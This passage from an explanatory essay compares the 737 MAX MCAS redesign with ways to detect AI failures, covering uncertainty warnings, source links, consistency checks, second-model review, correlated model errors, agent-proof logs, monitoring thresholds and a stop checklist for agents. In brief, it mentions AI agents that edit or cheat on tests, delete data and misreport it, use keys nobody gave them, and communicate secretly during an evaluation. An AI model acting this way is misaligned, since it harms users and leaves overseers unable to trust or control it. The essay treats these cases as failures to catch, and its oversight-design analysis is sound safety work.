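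Records of commands helped Hugging Face reconstruct the attack. It used AI tools to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. When it published its account on July 16, it still did not know which model was behind the attack.

Lion Air 610's flight recorder also stored detailed records, including every trim command, but investigators could read them only after the crash. A person or program can read an AI agent's commands and reasoning while the agent is still working, early enough to stop it, if someone has set up that monitoring.

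## Ways to make AI failures easier to notice and act on

Boeing revised its pilot training after the crashes, but the larger changes made the aircraft less dependent on pilots quickly recognizing a runaway stabilizer. Some of these changes have close counterparts in AI systems, but others depend on things that AI systems usually lack, such as a second sensor that fails independently of the first.

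### What changed on the 737 MAX

The original MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor. The aircraft's air-data computers checked each sensor's signal, but only for electrical faults such as a broken wire. A bent vane or a miscalibrated sensor still produced a signal that the computers labeled valid. The FAA calls this "valid erroneous" data, and the software can detect it only by comparing the signal with other data.

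The revised software therefore compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. Boeing chose this limit because healthy sensors also differ slightly, partly due to different airflow on each side of the nose, and a much lower limit would have disabled MCAS on aircraft with nothing wrong.

Boeing also limited what MCAS can do if a false signal gets through. It can now push the nose down only once for each high angle-of-attack reading, and using the thumb switches no longer resets it. If the stabilizer still moves too far from its starting position, the software turns MCAS off while the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the control column alone, so they don't have to find the cutout switches in time.

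The AOA DISAGREE message now works on every MAX. It appears when the sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, and its checklist sends the crew to the Airspeed Unreliable procedure. Boeing revised or added eight procedures in all. US airline pilots had to complete special training, including a simulator session, before flying the MAX again.

Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. A later upgrade addresses this. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that compare each sensor with how a working vane should behave. For example, a vane should swing briefly to a high angle as the aircraft lifts off, then return to near zero as it gains speed. If it doesn't, the software blocks or replaces the data and displays AOA FAIL with the side that failed.

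The upgrade also adds a switch to turn off the stick shaker when its warning is false. Canada's regulator had required this because the shaker's noise and vibration made it harder to keep flying safely.

| Change | Question it helps answer | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of both sensors | Is there time to respond? | MCAS turns off without action by the crew |
| One activation and a limit on stabilizer movement | Is there time to respond? | The crew can keep control with the column |
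| AOA DISAGREE on every MAX | Does the failure change anything perceptible? Is there a known response? | A message shows the disagreement and leads to a checklist |
| AOA FAIL message | Does the operator identify the cause? | The display names the faulty side |
| Stick shaker switch | Does the operator identify the cause? | The crew can work through a checklist without the noise |
| Revised runaway checklist | Is there a known response? | The wording covers movement in bursts |
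| Simulator training | Does the operator notice and identify the failure? | Pilots practice with the symptoms |

Boeing searched several million flight records for sensor failures and says the new monitors would have caught every one it found. This is encouraging, but Boeing ran the test itself, on past failures. Its account also doesn't include a false alarm rate, which matters because a false alarm can make the monitors discard data from a working sensor.

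### US rules on alerts and pilot response

U.S. law now deals with two of the problems the MAX crews had. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 requires new airliner designs to have an alerting system that helps the crew decide which problem to handle first. A related clause in the U.S. Code requires manufacturers' assumptions about pilot response times to take account of what human factors experts generally accept as realistic.

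The alerting requirement does not cover every aircraft Boeing is now building. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the requirement applies to designs submitted for approval on or after December 27, 2020. Air Data News' *FAA to review Boeing 737 MAX 10 crew alerting system* reports that Congress exempted the MAX 10 in 2022. In exchange, Congress required every MAX to get an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

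The deadlines for these additions depended on when the FAA approved the MAX 10, which it did on October 20, 2026 (CAPA, *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10*, 2026). Newly built MAX aircraft need the additions from October 2027, and those already in service need them by October 2029 (AVweb, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Until then, airlines can fly older MAX aircraft with the 2020 changes but without the AOA FAIL message or the new switch.

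The NTSB's seven recommendations from 2019 covered more than the MAX. The NTSB was concerned that the FAA was still using the same evaluation process for other current and future aircraft. In November 2020, the FAA reported that it had reviewed the MAX safety assessment, including how pilots would recognize and respond to failures, but was still planning how to assess other airliners. When it approved the smaller MAX 7, the FAA (2026) said that changes to the aircraft's flight-control software and alerts addressed NTSB recommendations and the 2020 law. It made a similar statement about the MAX 10.

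Those approvals cover only the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and they do not show that other manufacturers now test their assumptions about pilots properly. The NTSB had also asked for better methods of testing those assumptions, and for design standards for tools that help a crew diagnose a failure.

### Telling the user when an answer is uncertain

An AI system can make its errors easier to notice by marking the answers most likely to be wrong. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers of its explanations did. If the probabilities and the readers' ratings both follow bell-shaped curves, a user who objects to 5% of right answers would catch about a quarter of the errors by using the probabilities and about a tenth by reading the explanations.

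The wording of the warning also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. They still followed some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

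A warning is very easy to display, but it leads users to check some answers that turn out to be right. It also stops being useful if it appears on every answer. For example, a standard line saying that AI can make mistakes doesn't help someone who gets 50 answers in a day decide which ones to check.

The model can also give a wrong answer a high probability. These errors become harder to catch, because a user who has learned to check only the answers marked uncertain will skip them. The Royal Majesty's officers similarly relied on an alarm that had usually sounded when the GPS failed.

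### Links to sources

A link to a source gives the user a place to check an AI's answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), tested links and explanations in a controlled experiment. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system also provided sources.

Links help more with some kinds of error than others. Software can automatically check every citation against a law database and flag most invented court cases. But if an AI output cites a real decision and describes it falsely, a working link may make the error more convincing.

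Someone has to read the source to catch that kind of error. A link to the exact paragraph makes this much faster than a link to a 60-page decision. A quotation beside the claim is faster still, provided software copies it from the source instead of letting the model write it. The user can then compare two short passages. Neither method reveals an important exception that the summary left out.

### Inconsistent answers

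Asking a model the same question again can reveal that it guessed. Kalai and colleagues got three different birthdays for the same person from one model, and a user who saw all three would know that at least two were wrong.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes an automatic check for made-up answers. The software runs the same question through the model several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the capital of France" count as the same answer. It then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. A wide spread suggests that the answer is made up.

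Asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree works well for catching arbitrary guesses, but badly for mistakes the model makes consistently. If a model picks a birthday at random, the chance that three answers will match is only about 1 in 133,000. If it instead gives one particular wrong date 80% of the time, all three answers will be that date about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%), and the check would count the error as a confident answer.

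Each extra attempt also takes computing time, and the check can raise false alarms on questions with several good answers. For example, three different suggestions for a company name do not mean any of them is wrong.

People can also use inconsistency as a sign that an answer may be wrong. In the experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained contradictions. AI products often hide this kind of evidence because they usually show one polished answer.

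### Asking users to decide first

Users who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. A doctor who has written "pneumonia" will notice when the AI suggests heart failure. Seeing the suggestion first may lead the doctor to look for signs that fit it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several designs that made people think before accepting an AI recommendation, including one in which they made their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong AI output, more than explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

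The poor ratings are a practical problem, since users can switch to a product that doesn't interrupt them. Deciding first also takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, so it makes more sense for a few serious decisions than for every email. And it only works if users know enough to form an answer, which they often don't when they ask about an unfamiliar subject.

General pressure to be careful may not work as an easier substitute for asking users to answer before they see the AI's answer. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly reduce their errors. Asking users to answer first at least gives them a specific task at a specific time.

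### Review by a second model

Developers can ask a second model the same question and compare the answers, or give it the first model's work and ask it to find mistakes.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers tried the second approach on computer code. Models trained as critics caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. A second model can therefore be useful, but someone still has to check which of its objections are real.

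Comparing two models' answers can expose an error only when the answers differ, so the usual argument for doing it is that two models are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and a second model gives the same wrong answer to 60 of those 100. The comparison can expose at most 40 of the first model's errors, because the models agree on the other 60.

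| | First model right | First model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model gives the same answer | 855 | 60 | 915 |
| Second model gives a different answer | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The 45 in the table, also an invented figure, is the number of questions on which the second model disagrees with a right answer. The user has to check 85 disagreements to find 40 errors. Among the 915 answers that both models support, 6.6% are still wrong, down from 10% before the comparison, which is a much smaller improvement than most people would expect from a second opinion.

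If the models' errors were unrelated, comparing their answers would expose far more of them. Suppose each question has four options and the second model also gets 10% wrong, picking each of the three wrong options equally often. It would repeat only about 3 of the first model's 100 errors, so the comparison would expose the other 97.

In general, let *m* be the share of the first model's errors on which the second is also wrong, and *a* the share of those on which it gives the same wrong answer. Then

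largest share of errors that comparison can expose = 1 − *m* × *a*

If the errors are unrelated, *m* is 10% and *a* is one third. In the first example, *m* × *a* is 60%. For instance, the second model could be wrong on 69 of the 100 questions (*m* = 69%) and give the same answer on 87% of those (*a* = 87%).

### How often models make the same mistakes

Measured values of *a* are often high. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. It also found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

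At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the user can't tell which model to believe when most of them agree on a wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes the failure of voting to these shared errors. Part of the failure may simply come from giving weak models as much influence as the best one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many more models, including 349 from one public collection of results and 71 from another. Pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related models from Meta did so 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same answer on 99.87% of those, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A customer who used one to check the other would have caught almost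 none of these errors.

More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors. Upgrading both models may therefore reduce the total number of errors, but comparing their outputs may expose a smaller share of those that remain.

In an earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among them at random, about 23% would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%, which implies an average of about 61%.

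These results come from multiple-choice tests, and many of the models are now old. A multiple-choice question offers a few tempting wrong answers, while a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers, with little to make any one of them more likely. Two models guessing a birthday will probably disagree, so comparing their answers should expose errors about arbitrary facts better than it exposes popular misconceptions. But the user may not know which kind of error to expect.

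### Why a second sensor is a better check

The 737's two angle-of-attack sensors are on opposite sides of the nose, so a bird that bends the left vane usually leaves the right one alone. A repair shop's mistake with one sensor also does not change the other. Both can still fail together, for example if ice blocks them, but most of the failures Boeing had to worry about affect one at a time. Language models, however, learn from overlapping text, and developers train them in similar ways, so several models may learn the same mistake if it is common in that text.

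Another check on the redesigned MAX is more like comparing two models. The aircraft has two flight computers, and each now calculates what the other's trim command should be. If the results differ for a total of one second, the computer that detects the difference takes over and blocks the other's commands. The standby computer deliberately uses the same sensor data as the one in charge, because the FAA required protection against a fault inside a computer, and this comparison is good at finding one. If the shared data is wrong, however, both computers can calculate the same wrong command, so a separate check compares the sensors.

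Even this comparison produced a false alarm at first. During Boeing's test flights, a warning light came on because the two computers were receiving slightly different data. Boeing changed the software so that the light would come on only for real faults.

A second model is more useful when it has evidence the first did not use. If it has the original contract, it can check whether a summary gives the right payment date, even if both models would have guessed the same wrong date from memory. It can still misread the contract, but it is less likely to repeat the first model's error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that agreement among models does not make them reliable, and that reliability has to come from better models or from connecting them to sources.

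### Tests and logs that the agent cannot change

An agent's tests and records are better evidence if the agent cannot edit them. The developer can keep them under a separate account that the agent cannot access. If the agent then deleted a database and reported that everything was fine, it could not delete the record of its command.

Hiding the tests from agents prevents more cheating than making the tests read-only, but in the experiment by Zhong and colleagues it also made the agents worse at honest tasks.

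A log is useful only if someone looks at it in time. Separate software can simply monitor the result of the agent's work. For example, a program could count the customers in a database every minute and alert the owner if the number falls by more than 1% in an hour. The owner would learn of a large deletion within minutes, whatever the agent reported.

The owner has to choose that limit, much as Boeing chose its 5.5-degree limit. At 0.01%, ordinary account closures would set off the alert every day, and the owner would soon ignore it. At 50%, the agent could delete nearly half the customers unnoticed. Even a sensible limit would miss an agent that changed every customer's address without deleting anyone.

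Recording everything an agent does also creates a security risk, because the records may contain passwords or personal data that attackers could steal. Developers can keep secrets out of the records, but should leave enough detail for investigators to reconstruct what happened.

### A runaway checklist for AI agents

An operator who notices an AI failure still needs to know what to do. A checklist for AI agents modeled on the runaway stabilizer checklist might apply when an agent does any of the following:

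- uses a password or key that nobody gave it
- reaches a computer or account outside its task
- deletes, sends or publishes something without the required approval
- reports a result that outside evidence contradicts

The operator would then take these steps:

1. **Stop.** Pause the agent, along with any copies or scheduled tasks it has started.
2. **Isolate.** Cancel its passwords and keys, and block its network access.
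3. **Preserve records.** Copy its commands, messages and reasoning, and save the current state of the affected systems.
4. **Reverse.** Undo the changes or restore a backup.
5. **Verify independently.** Check the restored systems without relying on the agent's report.

The second step is necessary because stopping one process may not stop everything it started. Similarly, the trim wheel may keep turning after the pilots disengage the autopilot. Saving records comes before making repairs because a repair can destroy them, as OpenAI's did when it erased the agents' message board. The last step would have helped Jason Lemkin, whose agent told him his data was gone when he could still restore it.

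The closest published guidance comes from computer security. The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers containing an incident, preserving evidence, removing the cause and restoring systems. In 2025, NIST replaced it with broader recommendations that treat incident response as part of managing cybersecurity risk. Both apply fairly well to an AI agent that breaks into a network, since many of the necessary actions are the same as for a human intruder.

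Security incident procedures fit a false paragraph less well because security teams look for signs such as malicious software or a strange login, and an invented court case produces neither. The person responsible for the paragraph can still follow similar steps, but only after someone finds the error. They can withdraw the document, keep the original, tell people who may have relied on it, correct the text and check every source.

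### The need for a clear trigger

A checklist would work better if it began with a specific event that requires stopping the agent, rather than "Stop the agent if something seems wrong." Agents often do odd things that turn out to be harmless, so the person on duty has to weigh a vague worry against the certain disruption of stopping work. OpenAI's on-call staff faced this choice in June 2026 and let the evaluation continue. If a written rule had required them to stop the evaluation whenever supposedly separate agents communicated, they would not have had to make that choice.

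Such a rule would also stop some harmless evaluations. A company can tolerate this more easily if stops cause little disruption, for example if the agent saves its progress and can resume an hour later. If every stop wastes a week of computing, staff will look for reasons not to apply the rule.

The trigger also has to be something that people or software can observe. An operator can see that an agent has used an unknown password, but not that it has "misunderstood the task". The FAA's 2020 wording for the stabilizer is a compromise because it covers both continuous movement, which is easy to recognize, and movement that the pilot has to judge.

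### Stopping without a diagnosis

The main advantage of a general stop is that it works for failures nobody anticipated, as the cutout switches did for the LNI043 captain. An operator can likewise pause an agent without knowing whether it misread the request, followed an attacker's instructions or was trying to pass a test. The operator can then investigate without the agent doing more damage.

Stopping can cause problems too. An agent stopped while moving files may leave some in the old location and some in the new one, so a program that needs all of them no longer works. The 2012 NIST guide warns that disconnecting a compromised computer can cause malicious software to destroy the data on it. The cutout switches also disabled the electric trim that the Ethiopian crew needed to raise the nose. An operator who takes away an agent's access should therefore make sure that people can still reach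 the backups and repair tools.

Once an agent has done something irreversible, stopping it only prevents further damage. A company can't recall an email after the customer has read it, and canceling a stolen password doesn't take back information an intruder has already read. Safeguards for these actions have to work before the agent acts.

One method is to make an agent's actions reversible. An email system can hold the agent's messages for 10 minutes before sending them, and a storage system can keep deleted files for 30 days. The delay gives the operator time to notice an error that would otherwise be permanent. It also slows the work, and 10 minutes won't help if nobody looks at the messages until the next morning.

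The other method is to require a person's approval only for irreversible actions. At Anthropic's estimated rate of 0.8%, a person would have to approve only 1 action in 125, and could give each one more attention than if they had to approve every action. But the software has to recognize which actions are irreversible. If it treats a permanent deletion as an ordinary file change, the agent will carry it out without approval.
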